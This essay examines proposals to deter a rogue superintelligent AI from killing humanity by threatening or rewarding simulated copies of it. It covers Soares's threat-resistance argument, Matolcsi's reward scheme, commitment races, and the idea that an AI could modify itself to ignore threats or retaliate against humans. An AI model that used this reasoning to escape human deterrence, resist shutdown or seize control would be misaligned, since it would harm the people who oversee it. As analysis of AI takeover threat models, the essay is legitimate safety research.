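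Yudkowsky has suggested that when agents disagree about what is fair, an agent should accept an offer it considers unfair just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game thinks $10 should be split evenly, and the proposer wants to keep $6. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he expects a little less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, and she still gets $4 most of the time. A blackmailer's fair share is nothing, so under this rule the agent always refuses blackmail. When the disagreement is sincere and large, the rule often leaves both sides with nothing. If each player believes they deserve $8 of the $10, the responder accepts the proposer's demand less than a quarter of the time.

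## Why threatening simulated copies may fail

Yudkowsky and Soares note in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, that once an AI has taken over the world, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Simulation deterrence avoids this problem by punishing a copy of the AI in a world where humans won. Nelson's first promise was only to shut down the copy, but harsher versions would make it suffer. A rogue AI with a threat-resistant policy may ignore these threats for the same reasons it would ignore a blackmailer.

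### Soares's argument

Soares makes the case in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), mostly as a dialogue with an imaginary interlocutor who keeps proposing new ways to bargain with a superintelligence. One proposal involves an AI that cares only about keeping its own reward signal at 1 for as long as possible. In the few worlds where humans survive, they would run a great many copies of this AI and set the reward to 0 for every copy that betrayed them. The interlocutor expects the AI to conclude that it is almost certainly a copy and hand over half the universe.

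Soares replies that this is a threat. He argues that an AI that gives in to threats will receive more of them and end up with many copies that get an average reward of 0.5, while an AI that refuses will very probably have only one copy, with a reward of 1. The interlocutor objects that refusing would leave the AI with less reward in total, because humans would create all those copies and give them no reward. Soares doubts that humans would create the copies once they knew doing so had no effect.

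The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Punishing copies costs the surviving civilization something, and it would do this only to change how rogue AIs behave. The plan is therefore a threat.
2. An agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them, from humans and from anyone else it might meet.
3. A superintelligent AI will therefore refuse, unless it expects the punishment to come even if refusing is its settled policy.
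4. To meet that condition, the survivors must be able to tell whether the AI gives in, see that it does not, and punish it anyway, knowing that this achieves nothing.
5. People who make the threat because it might work would stop once they learned that it did not, so they fail the condition.
6. The threat will therefore not change what the AI does.

Soares writes about agents that use logical decision theory (LDT), his name for whatever turns out to be the correct and complete theory in the same family as FDT. He offers a "pretty-strong guess" about how such agents would fare among the others they are likely to meet.

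The general condition for deterrence shows how much depends on whether the survivors would punish anyway. Let h be the chance that a surviving civilization punishes copies of an AI that it already knows will refuse. As before, p is the chance that humans keep control, N is the number of copies and c is what sparing people costs an AI in base reality. Let D be what each copy loses by refusing. For an AI that adds up the losses of all its copies and has only this threat to consider, refusing is the better policy when

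p·h·N·D < (1 − p)·c.

This is the earlier inequality with h in place of f, the follow-through probability. Suppose that p is one in ten, that a punished copy loses everything it wants (D = 1), and that sparing people would lose the AI a hundredth of that. With one copy, the AI should refuse if h is below 9%. With a thousand copies, it should refuse only if h is below about one in 11,000. The interlocutor therefore has a point that, with enough copies, even a very small chance of pointless punishment can make the AI give in.

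Human reluctance to waste resources is not enough for Soares's argument, so he also points to the other agents the AI might meet. If the AI gives in to humans, it will also have to give in to aliens and other AIs that use the same tactic, and they can multiply copies just as easily. If a thousand simulated punishments could sway an AI, it has even more reason to avoid a reputation for giving in.

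### Would people punish anyway?

Nelson's plug fits the definition of a threat less neatly than torture does. Pulling it uses no resources and even frees some computing power, whereas building the copy and running it until it makes its decision does use resources. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), a LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin, suggested comparing what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat with what it would lose by never having made it. When a bank repossesses a house because the owner has stopped paying, it is only looking after its own interests, so the owner would be foolish to treat this as a threat and ignore it. Samin agreed. By this test, the plug is still a threat if the survivors would never have built the copy except to influence rogue AIs. It would not be a threat if they were running such simulations anyway, perhaps for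 historical research, and shut down any AI that turned violent because it was dangerous to keep.

Survivors might also punish out of anger, or because they had given their word. Anger seems unreliable, because the copy has harmed only simulated people, whom the survivors themselves exposed to it, and the AI it copies never existed in their world. A promise may be more dependable, since some people keep promises long after there is any advantage in doing so. But whether survivors would have to punish depends on what they promised. Nelson first promised to shut down any copy that went ahead, whether or not doing so helped. His later Open Promise binds its signatories only to promises that would have improved humanity's prospects. If every rogue AI ignored threats, no promise of punishment would qualify, so the signatories would owe nothing and the Open Promise would have an h of zero.

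Another reason states give for punishing someone who cannot be deterred is that it deters everyone else. Samin had claimed that the threat of prison would not work on smarter people. One reader answered that a clever person should still take the threat seriously, because the state has an interest in following through as an example to others. Samin replied that a society of mostly smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly.

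The reader's point has some force against Soares. Some rogue AIs may well give in to threats, and a surviving civilization might run its simulations because of them. If it draws copies at random and cannot tell in advance which ones will refuse, it will punish the resistant ones along with the rest. Refusing then doesn't keep an AI out of the simulations, and h is about as high as f. But a civilization with an aligned superintelligence may be able to recognize the resistant AIs from their code and save money by leaving them out.

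### Stubborn punishers

Soares's interlocutor also asks what happens if he reasons badly and carries out the threat for no particular reason. Soares says that the punishment would then not really depend on whether the AI gives in, so the AI might as well ignore it. But if a person punishes every copy that attacks and spares every copy that does not, the punishment does depend on what the AI does, however bad the person's reasons are, and the AI can avoid it by complying.

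A commenter raised a similar objection to Samin's claim that an agent should respond to a threat from a stone with the word "Threat" on it exactly as it would to a threat from a person. The commenter asked about a boulder rolling toward a car, since any sensible driver would swerve. Samin answered that the right response depends on how the boulder got there. If it fell by itself, swerving will not bring more boulders, but if somebody turned himself into a boulder because he expected drivers to swerve, a driver with the right policy keeps going.

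People who train themselves to be vengeful after reading about simulation deterrence are clearly boulders of the second kind. People who are vengeful because evolution made them so are closer to the first, so their threats might have a better chance of working. Soares is still not sure that the AI would give in to them. If evolved aliens are common, many of them could claim that their spite evolved too, and an AI that accepted this excuse might lose most of what it had.

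Soares concedes that an LDT agent can give in to people foolish enough to carry out useless threats. It will do so if giving in would not give anything else it could plausibly meet a reason to cripple its own mind and hide the evidence in order to exploit the agent. More generally, he says the agent's behavior depends on whom it expects to deal with. His example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An LDT agent normally defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But suppose only 10% of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. With typical payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, an agent that cooperates with rocks averages 3, while one that defects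 against them averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Let s be the share of potential threateners who would punish a refusal whatever the AI's policy, and assume that the others make threats only if they expect the AI to give in. If the AI cannot tell them apart, giving in means meeting every demand, and refusing means suffering the damage from a share s. Refusing is better when s is less than the demand divided by the damage, the same threshold as for the blackmailer's error rate. If the threatened damage is a hundred times the demand, giving in is better once stubborn punishers make up more than 1% of potential threateners. Soares thinks that they are rarer than this once agents are weighted by their wealth, but he gives no figures, and it is hard to see where anyone would get them.

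An AI that can tell which threateners are truly stubborn might give in only to them, but others would then have a reason to become truly stubborn too. The interlocutor asks whether a superintelligence could distinguish humans, who really are that mad, from aliens who have altered their own minds. Soares answers that it could, and that it would use the humans' stupidity to hack them. That may be true of humans who share a world with the AI, but the punishers live in a world where humans won, and the original AI cannot reach them.

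Samin himself recommends giving in some of the time. He extends Yudkowsky's rule for responding to unfair offers, which ensures that no one gains by making them, to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time and still leave him with an average of 1.85, less than he would get from the fair arrangement.

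This kind of agent can often yield in a game of chicken because a crash would also be terrible for the other driver. Humans would lose much less by punishing copies. Suppose they gain G when the AI gives in and lose k when they have to punish it, with each weighted by the chance of the world in which it happens. The AI can then give in with a probability of at most k/(G + k) before the threat benefits humans on average. When k is a thousandth of G, this is about 0.1%. The less the survivors lose by carrying out the punishment, the less often this kind of agent will give in.

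All of this assumes that threateners adapt to the AI's policy rather than the reverse. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflicts involving AI, told Samin that both sides face the same problem, since each would like to fix its policy first and let the other adapt. The commenter said that some asymmetries may favor potential victims, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but that others might favor the threateners. Soares's argument works only if the asymmetries favor refusal, and he again relies on his guess about which agents exist to claim that they do.

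Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a CDT agent may gain by committing to act like an LDT agent when the commitment causes others to predict its behavior differently, but that it won't necessarily act like one elsewhere. A rogue AI in base reality cannot cause anything in a world where humans won. If it follows CDT, a policy of refusing to give in to threats may protect it from aliens it meets later, but it has no reason to expect the policy to protect it from the simulators.

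### What the punishers would have to know

Soares also requires that the punishers be able to tell whether the AI gives in. Elsewhere in the post, he explains how hard this is for people deciding whether to release a boxed AI. The AI might hide a password in a part of its mind too obscure for them to understand, and cooperate only with beings capable enough to find it. The humans could not tell a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one, so their decision would not depend on what the AI was going to do, and the AI would have no reason to treat them well.

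Commenters disputed whether humans could ever meet this standard. One thought Yudkowsky had once held that a human could cooperate with such an agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky replied that the weaker players he had in mind could still simulate the other players faithfully, and that he had not realized they were discussing humans. Another commenter added that humans currently cannot choose which AI to build based on how it would later treat them, so the AI has no reason to reward them for building it.

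The surviving civilization is in a much better position than people with a boxed AI, because it can run the copy and watch what it does instead of predicting its behavior from the outside. If the copy cannot tell that it is in a simulation, it will behave as the original would have. It may spare people for a year and kill them in the next, but an aligned superintelligence could check whether the copy had really committed itself. Soares's requirement that the survivors be able to tell is probably the easiest part of his argument for a defender of the scheme to answer, at least if the simulations are good enough. But the copies may keep refusing. After a thousand refusals, the survivors will know that their threat does not work on that kind of AI, and they will have to decide whether to run more copies.

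### Refusing to understand

LessWrong users had debated much of this in 2010 while discussing Nelson's promise. One commenter argued that a rogue AI has an incentive to modify itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it cannot understand such threats. When humans later simulate the AI, they will find that it has already made itself immune, even though they seem to move first by announcing the promise long before it exists. This resembles Schelling's advice to cut off communication with a blackmailer, except that the AI does so by modifying itself.

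Another user replied to the commenter's post that the idea would defeat deterrence if every AI modified itself to ignore threats from everyone, including agents it considers irrational, and if every deterrence simulation counted as a threat. He asked what reason there was to believe either.

A different reply was that humans could resolve to punish the AI whether or not they expected it to blind itself. An AI that foresaw this might decide against doing so. The user who suggested this worked out when self-modification would still pay, for an AI that wants only to complete a calculation:

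- Pg is the AI's estimate of its chance of completing the calculation if it leaves the Earth alone.
- Pb is its estimate of that chance if it turns the Earth into computing hardware. This is a little higher, because nobody is left to switch it off.
- Pn is its estimate of the chance that it is not in a simulation.

An AI that has blinded itself goes ahead and takes the Earth. It succeeds with probability Pb if it is real, and never if it is a copy, so its overall chance is Pb·Pn. An AI that leaves itself as it is will comply, and its chance is Pg in either case. It should therefore modify itself only if

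Pb·Pn > Pg.

Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of success if it blinds itself and is not a copy (Pb), and a 95% chance if it does not blind itself (Pg). If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a copy, then its probability of not being a copy (Pn) is 90%, and blinding itself gives it an 89.1% chance of success, which is worse than not blinding itself. If it puts the chance of being a copy at only 2%, blinding itself gives it a 97% chance, which is better. The two options are equal when Pn is about 96%. The user noted that Pn comes from the AI's prior, since nothing it observes in a perfect simulation could change it, and concluded that people should not build an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

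The calculation treats Pn as fixed, so its inequality is reliable only if humans really do create and punish copies of AIs that have blinded themselves. If they would not, an AI that blinds itself is almost certainly real, so its Pn is close to 1 and it should modify itself whenever Pb is greater than Pg, which is nearly always. The inequality also leaves out a drawback of self-modification, since an AI that cannot understand threats may fail to notice real dangers.

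### Whose fate matters

Another participant in the 2010 discussion had a simpler answer to anyone who threatened to simulate her and torture the simulation: "Bring on the torture!" She reasoned that if she was the original, nobody could touch her. If she was a simulation, nothing she did could affect the outcome in the real world, and such a desperate threat meant that her side was winning there. She would put up with some torture for the sake of the original, and she expected every copy of herself to agree.

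The reply was that this works only for an agent that cares solely about what happens to the original, since a copy of such an agent would willingly sacrifice itself. But Nelson's AI wants C, and a simulated calculation of C is as real to it as any other. Pulling the plug would therefore deprive the AI of something it values, whether it is the original or the copy. She granted this for what she called a contrived example, but added that a more careful theory of computation might require C to leave some particular physical trace, and that few AIs would have a goal so convenient for the people threatening them.

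A third user suggested that her position amounted to giving events in the simulation less weight, and illustrated this with made-up payoffs. An agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is real, it loses 10 by complying and gains 50 by defying. If it is simulated, it gains 10 by complying and loses 100 by defying. With equal weights, complying averages 0 and defying averages −25, so the agent complies. If simulated payoffs count for only a thousandth as much, complying averages about −5 and defying about 25, so it defies. Defying is worth 60 more than complying in reality and 110 less in the simulation, so the agent will defy whenever it gives simulated payoffs less than about 55% of the weight of real ones.

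How much a threat against simulated copies matters to an AI depends on its goals. A paperclip maximizer that counts only physical paperclips would not care about losing simulated factories. At the other extreme is an AI that cares about its own reward signal. Its copy has no reason to suffer for the original, so defying the threat would be out of character. Threats of shutdown or low reward can therefore influence only some AIs, and even those may refuse to comply if they have a threat-resistant policy.

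### Coercion and retaliation

Nelson saw part of this problem from the beginning, and in *Things that could go wrong* (2007) he listed ways an AI might be immune to deterrence. Most involve a mistake, such as programmers giving the AI an axiom that its world is not a simulation, and he noted that AIs with such flaws would on average achieve less of what they wanted. He did not say this about the last item on the list, an AI with an explicit goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even when allowing it would serve its other goals.

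Five years later, Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* attributed the refusal to the AI's decision theory instead of its goals. An AI might regard this kind of deterrence as "coercion" and have a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. Nelson described such a decision theory as non-standard. Soares thinks the correct decision theory recommends ignoring threats, which would make the case Nelson considered odd the normal one among superintelligences.

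The AI could retaliate, leaving people worse off than if they had made no threat. It cannot reach the people who would run the simulations, but it can harm those in its own world, who made the promise or allowed others to make it. If it was going to kill everyone anyway, it can do little more to them, short of torture. The danger is greatest if the AI would otherwise have left people something, out of indifference or slight kindness, but now treats them as blackmailers. Retaliating would also use some of the AI's resources, and it would have to retaliate even when doing so could no longer prevent the threat. Its retaliation would therefore be hard to believe in for the same reason as the humans' promised punishment.

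Even a defender of simulation deterrence may prefer not to use punishments. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which proposes offering AIs ten planets for sparing the Earth, Matolcsi concedes that Soares might be right that a smart AI would refuse to give in to threats. His main objection to torturing copies is moral. He thinks it is wrong to deliberately produce what another agent least wants, even if that agent is not sentient, and worse if it is. If most survivors agreed, h would be low whichever decision theory is correct, and a rogue AI that had read enough about its makers could probably work this out.

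## Whether a promised reward escapes the objection

Matolcsi thinks Soares's objection does not apply to his scheme, because the scheme threatens nobody. A copy that spares its humans gets ten planets, and one that kills them will usually still get a server to run on. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argues that AIs with most kinds of goals would be glad that the simulators created more versions of them. Matolcsi wants every copy to gain from existing, partly for moral reasons and partly so that a rogue AI will not classify the deal as a threat. If the deal really is an offer, a threat-resistant policy gives the AI no reason to turn it down, just as an FDT agent that refuses to pay a blackmailer will still pay the driver who takes it out of the desert.

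### Worse off than what?

The usual way of telling threats from offers goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline, and Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

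Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on whether refusing it leaves someone worse off than she would normally have been, not on its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. The robber is making a threat, because a passerby who keeps her money would normally go unharmed. The drug company is making an offer, because a patient who does not buy the drug would have died of the disease anyway.

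Threats are harder to tell from offers when "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, and who one day says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

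One possible baseline for a copy that refuses Matolcsi's deal is that nobody ever creates it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would probably have chosen this baseline. He rejected Nozick's, and the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates why with a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out whatever the proposer contributes to the situation. Without the simulators there is no copy, and a server is better than nothing, so the deal is an offer. Even Nelson's plug is hardly a threat by this baseline, since a copy that he shuts down is no worse off than one he never built. The test that Samin accepted counts the plug as a threat because it depends only on what the threatener loses.

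The survivors might instead have run the simulation without conditions, perhaps out of curiosity about their own history. The baseline is then whatever they would have done with the AI afterwards. The server is a bonus if they would have switched the AI off, but if they would have let it go on ruling its simulated world, stopping the AI leaves it worse off.

The AI might prefer a third baseline, on which it keeps control of the world it has conquered. Compared with that, retirement on a server is a great loss. But Nozick let the recipient choose only between what people expect and what morality requires, and few people would say that morality requires leaving a world to an AI that has killed everyone in it. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preference to decide in every case. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer who fires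 people for not working would then be threatening them. An AI would likewise prefer to get ten planets for nothing, so Gorr's view would make a conditional offer of ten planets a threat.

David Zimmerman's example of a coercive offer is closer to the simulators' position. An employer offers a destitute person on an island a job at starvation wages, while making sure that nobody builds a boat to leave. The job is better than nothing, but Zimmerman compares it with what the person could get if the employer did not interfere. The simulators also control all of the copy's alternatives, but without their interference the copy would not be better off, because it would not exist.

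Most of these philosophers wanted to know when pressure is wrong, or when it excuses the person who gives in. A threat-resistant AI has the narrower aim of not attracting proposals that leave it worse off. Soares uses a test that fits this aim in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He calls a proposal a threat, in the technical sense, if the proposers would have no reason to make it to an AI that was going to refuse, and if the AI would be better off had they never made it. The first condition also holds for most honest offers, since a shopkeeper gains nothing by making offers to people who never buy, so it is mainly the second that distinguishes threats from offers. Its baseline is a world without the proposal, in which nobody creates the copies unless the survivors would have run the simulations for some other reason.

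### Paperclips and experiences

If a paperclip maximizer that counts physical paperclips wherever they are refuses the deal, it has exactly as many as it would have had without the scheme. It gets the whole universe where it won and nothing where humans won, whether or not they simulate it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, gave an example with two equally likely universes. The AI gives up less than a hundred-millionth of the universe it controls to spare people, and the survivors give it a millionth of theirs. By complying, it ends up with about 1.00000099 universes instead of one. It also loses nothing if it is removed from a simulated world, because there are no physical paperclips there. For this AI, the deal is therefore an offer under any of the three baselines.

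Now suppose an AI cares about the experiences of its own copies, rates each copy's life from 0 to 1, and wants the average to be as high as possible. Without the scheme there is one copy, which rules the universe and gets a 1. Then the survivors promise to run nine simulated copies for every real one. If the AI's policy is to refuse and each simulated life is worth 0.2, its average falls to 0.28. If complying gives every copy 0.95, it should comply, but it is still worse off than if nobody had thought of the scheme. By Soares's test this is a threat, even though nobody hurts any of the copies and each may be glad to exist.

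This result depends on the AI averaging over its copies' lives. If it adds them up instead, nine lives at 0.2 each raise its total from 1 to 2.8 even when it refuses, so the scheme is an offer again. Soares says only that the AI weights its experiences by the number of copies having them, which could mean averaging or adding. His verdict fits an AI that averages, or one that estimates what its own life is likely to be like given that it may be any of the copies.

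Soares does not think the number of copies would influence a paperclip maximizer. In his example, humans survive in only one in a billion possible worlds but simulate the AI a trillion times there, so the copies outnumber the originals a thousand to one. He argued that the AI would still choose the policy that produces the most paperclips, and that all the resources in that one world in a billion could not make up for giving away the universe. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi asks for only one planet. Soares agreed that he had misread the proposal and that the smaller request could make the deal worthwhile, but maintained that the simulations and their number add nothing. Greenblatt accepted that simulating an AI that does count its copies could be a threat. He set that case aside, though he thought the survivors could probably make a deal with AIs that are happy to be simulated if they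 get enough in return.

Matolcsi's rule that every copy must gain from existing means that the promised reward would fail to deter one kind of AI. Such an AI is miserable and wishes it had never existed, but does not want to be switched off because it still hopes to turn the universe into paperclips. Matolcsi would not simulate AIs like this, because creating more of them would harm them. He thinks that would be wrong, and suspects that they might treat it as a threat. An AI in this state could therefore conclude that it is not in a simulation run by people like Matolcsi, and that it can kill everyone without losing a reward. He thinks such an AI is unlikely and accepts the risk.

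### Fooling a young AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that simulating the AI millions of times would not work and distracted from the good part of the proposal, which was the trade. He also thought it was dangerous, because anyone who fools a young superintelligence can probably expect retaliation from adult ones. He did not say which ones, but one candidate is the AI itself, once it has matured and worked out that it gave up too much in the trade.

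Matolcsi answered that he offers AIs only deals that are good for them and was not trying to fool anyone into acting against their own interests. He took the word "bamboozle" from one of Soares's headings because he liked the sound of it. A footnote to his post describes the plan as "us in more successful worlds paying for our salvation in unluckier worlds".

This is a good answer as long as the AI's estimates are about right. But Matolcsi also considered tampering with the thoughts of simulated AIs so that they underestimate humanity's chances. A real AI that calculates a very low chance then couldn't trust its calculation. If the chance really is that low, and the survivors have not raised the payment to match, the AI gives up a planet for less than it is worth, which is close to what Habryka warned about. Matolcsi was not sure that such tampering would be ethical, and thought the plan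 could work without it.

Another of Matolcsi's examples is harder to classify. God tells a paperclip maximizer and a corkscrew maximizer that they are the only AIs in existence and that one of them is in a simulation. If the simulated one gives up a planet, it will get ten real ones, but if the real one does, it will get nothing in return. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet. If the corkscrew maximizer turns out to be the simulated one, the paperclip maximizer has lost a planet and nobody has made paperclips in return. It made a good bet and lost, so nobody cheated it. But for the deal to benefit a UDT agent that wants paperclips, there must have been some chance that the simulators would choose to simulate and pay a paperclip maximizer. Matolcsi's scheme can provide this chance by drawing copies from the same distribution as the AIs that actually take over.

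### From deterrence to purchase

Matolcsi believes his scheme is basically acausal trade described in terms of simulations. This seems right for the paperclip maximizer, since it makes no difference whether a copy of it ever wakes up in a simulation. The survivors only need to know what it would have done. Greenblatt argued that any accurate enough prediction would work, and that predicting the AI without simulating it would avoid the moral problem of creating AIs that may be sentient.

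Survivors also have to deliver a promised reward when it works, whereas they never have to carry out a threat that works on every AI. If the reward works on every AI, they owe each of them ten planets. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who simply wants as many flourishing planets as possible, since the survivors give up more planets than they save. He would make the trade anyway because he does not want his friends and their children to be killed.

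Running more copies reduces the reward people must provide only for AIs that care what happens to those copies, and for them the scheme is most like a threat. A paperclip maximizer must be given the full reward, and it may also haggle over the amount. It would give up one planet by sparing the Earth, and people might be willing to give it a thousand in return, so any number in between leaves both sides better off. An AI that follows Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers would accept an offer near the bottom of that range only some of the time.

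The survivors also need a threat-resistant policy. A paperclip maximizer that would kill people because it wants the Earth's matter is not extorting anyone, so paying it to leave them alone is an ordinary purchase. An AI that has no use for the Earth but plans to kill people unless somebody pays is extorting them, and paying it would give harmless AIs a reason to become dangerous. Matolcsi also addresses the related problem that an AI might do better by seizing the world than by behaving well from the start. If a capable AI in a simulation decides not to scheme and lets its training align it, the survivors will restore it as it was before training changed its values and reward it at least as well as they would an AI that took over and handed power to an aligned successor.

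Matolcsi would still run the simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason like a UDT agent. He thinks there is a decent chance that it will follow CDT, as he believes many people do, and a CDT agent will comply only if it thinks it may be a copy. Habryka replied that people's natural responses to threats show that few of them follow CDT. Matolcsi also argues that simulations would probably take few resources compared with the reward, and that splitting the reward among many copies would take no extra resources. Finally, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that the survivors will need some kind of simulation anyway, to find out what the rogue AIs would have wanted and which of them would have spared people.

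Greenblatt noticed that the AI has to make most of the sacrifices needed to spare people during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting what a surviving civilization would do. If its choice does not depend on whether that civilization would reward it, the civilization has no reason to do so. Greenblatt suggested that a binding commitment from humanity might solve this. Simulations have a further advantage here because the AI only has to suspect that it is in one.

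### When the reward is survival

An AI that wants only to survive would be content with the server, so it would have no reason to comply if refusing copies always got one. For AIs of this kind, Matolcsi therefore replaces the guarantee with his scale of survival chances. A copy that refuses has at most a 25% chance of surviving. He keeps that chance above zero because he wants even the refusers to gain from existing.

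Compared with never existing, a 25% chance of survival is a gain, so the terms are an offer. But the simulators let other refusing AIs live on servers, and compared with them, this AI loses a great deal. Switching it off also differs from withholding planets, because the survivors have other uses for the planets, while switching off a server frees almost no resources. They would therefore switch the AI off only to create the incentive.

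The AI's own estimate of its chances supports the same conclusion. Suppose again that there are nine copies for every real AI, that the AI may be any of them, real or copy, and that a real AI is certain to survive whatever it does. Without the scheme, the AI's chance of survival would be 100%.

| The AI's policy | A copy's chance | The AI's overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 25% | 32.5% |
| Spare the people | 50% | 55% |
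| Hand over power | 100% | 100% |

No policy leaves the AI better off than it would have been without the scheme, and two of the three leave it much worse off. Matolcsi's terms are therefore close to a threat, at least for an AI that thinks about its copies in this way. They might still work, because this AI has no use for the universe and loses almost nothing by its own standards if it hands the universe over. By the same arithmetic as in the blackmail cases, it should refuse only if it is nearly certain that refusing keeps it out of the simulations. But it can hand over the universe only once, and Matolcsi conceded to Habryka that others could offer it similar deals, so giving everything to humans would probably be unwise.

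Milder terms could avoid the problem. Suppose that a real AI has a 95% chance of surviving if it keeps power, because aliens or accidents might still destroy it. The survivors could give copies that refuse the same 95% chance and guarantee survival to copies that hand over power. Refusing would then leave the AI exactly as well off as if nobody had simulated it, so by Soares's test the terms would be an offer rather than a threat. With nine copies for every real AI, the AI should accept as long as giving up power lowers a real AI's chance of survival by less than 45 percentage points. But if a real AI were certain to survive by keeping power, the survivors would have nothing better to offer and could influence it only by making refusal worse.

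## Would a real AI be threat-resistant?

Soares's objection applies only to an AI that has a policy of refusing threats, and Matolcsi doubts that the first AI to take over the world will have one. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he called his critics "weirdly overconfident" that it would follow updateless decision theory rather than something closer to causal decision theory. He agreed with them about ideal agents but thought an AI that had only just seized power might be far from ideal.

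Habryka replied that even people do not respond to threats as CDT recommends. This is often true, but UDT is not the only possible explanation. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, notes that even an agent who looks only at consequences will refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if paying would invite more bullying. Schwarz pointed out that pride can have the same effect. When an armed robber demands a wallet, most people hand it over, as CDT recommends. Human behavior is therefore weak evidence about which theory an AI would follow, though it shows that a mind can resist many threats without following UDT.

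Even a very reflective AI might not settle on UDT. Wei Dai, who first proposed the theory, wrote in the same discussion that he no longer fully endorsed it. He still preferred it to any other specific theory he knew, but he thought it had many open problems and that somebody might find a replacement. He also noted that an AI built to use UDT might never abandon it, because by UDT's own standards it might never have a reason to.

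### What a CDT agent would change about itself

An AI that starts out with CDT may not keep it. As Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will make itself refuse future blackmailers, because the change causes them to leave it alone.

Wei Dai found it puzzling that an agent who cares only about the one real world would want to bind its later self, which will know more. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the earlier and later selves have different incentives. An agent stranded in the desert is better off if the driver predicts that she will pay him for rescuing her, but once she has been rescued and is standing at the cash machine, she is better off not paying.

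But CDT recommends the change only where it will have some effect, so the agent's new code will contain an exception for threats that depend on predictions made before the change.

Suppose people publish a promise of simulations in 2026 and a rogue AI rewrites itself in 2040. If the AI is in base reality, the rewrite cannot affect the promise or the survivors. If it is a copy, the simulators have already built it and are watching. Refusing might still help a copy if the simulators would then spare it because they saw that shutting it down was pointless. But if they shut down every copy that attacks, as Nelson first promised, a copy that refuses loses everything it wants. A CDT agent that believed such a promise would keep complying with it, even while making itself immune to any blackmailer it might meet later.

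A CDT agent might still refuse if it cared a good deal about other copies of itself. If the survivors run their copies one after another and stop once they see that the threat does not work, an early copy could refuse in order to spare the later ones, though it would be giving up its own chances.

Anyone who wants to threaten a CDT agent therefore has a reason to do so before it exists. The advantage of threatening early disappears if the AI's makers have trained it to refuse all threats, including those made before it existed, or if it finds the arguments for UDT convincing and becomes a UDT agent.

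### Open to everyone

The exception that lets humans influence a CDT agent also lets others influence it. Aliens and distant AIs that run simulations are as far beyond its causal reach as the human survivors are, so rewriting itself doesn't protect it from them. Greenblatt argued that AIs of this kind would plausibly lose everything they have to whoever applies the pressure. Simulation deterrence therefore fails if the AI ignores pressure from simulators, and if the AI responds to it, humans have to compete with every other simulator for whatever the AI will give up.

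Greenblatt expected simulators to bid against one another for the AI's resources until they gained nothing by bidding for more. People could still bargain with whoever ended up with the resources, but they should not expect a windfall from an AI that is easy to pressure. Matolcsi had suggested that humans might come first, because their simulations would be the most salient possibility to an AI developed on Earth, but on reflection he thought this less likely.

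The dilemma is a weaker objection to the modest request that the AI leave the Earth alone. Greenblatt guessed that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would be enough to keep it from killing people. If the AI has already bound itself to protect the Earth when it starts to worry about other simulators, those simulators can compete only for the rest of its resources.

The harm an AI would suffer from being open to threats also does not imply that it will be threat-resistant. Distant simulators can exploit it only after it has become powerful and started to think about them, so no earlier losses of this kind would have weeded out AIs with the weakness. A CDT agent that notices the problem has no reason of its own to fix it.

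### Commitment races

An agent that wants to be immune to future threats has to change itself before the threateners decide whether to threaten it. The threateners also want to commit first, and Kokotajlo calls this contest a commitment race. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Each side still gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, since an agent that looks only at consequences will give in to any commitment it already knows about.

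Who comes first in such a race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on calendar dates. A promise made in 2026 comes first if the AI learns of it before settling its own policy on threats, which is likely if the AI has trained on the public internet. The AI could still get ahead by resolving to ignore all such promises before considering any of them. A UDT agent does something similar when it chooses a policy from the standpoint it had before learning anything. The survivors will see how the copies behave before deciding whether to punish them. If the survivors consider only consequences, they will give in to a copy that has firmly committed to refusing.

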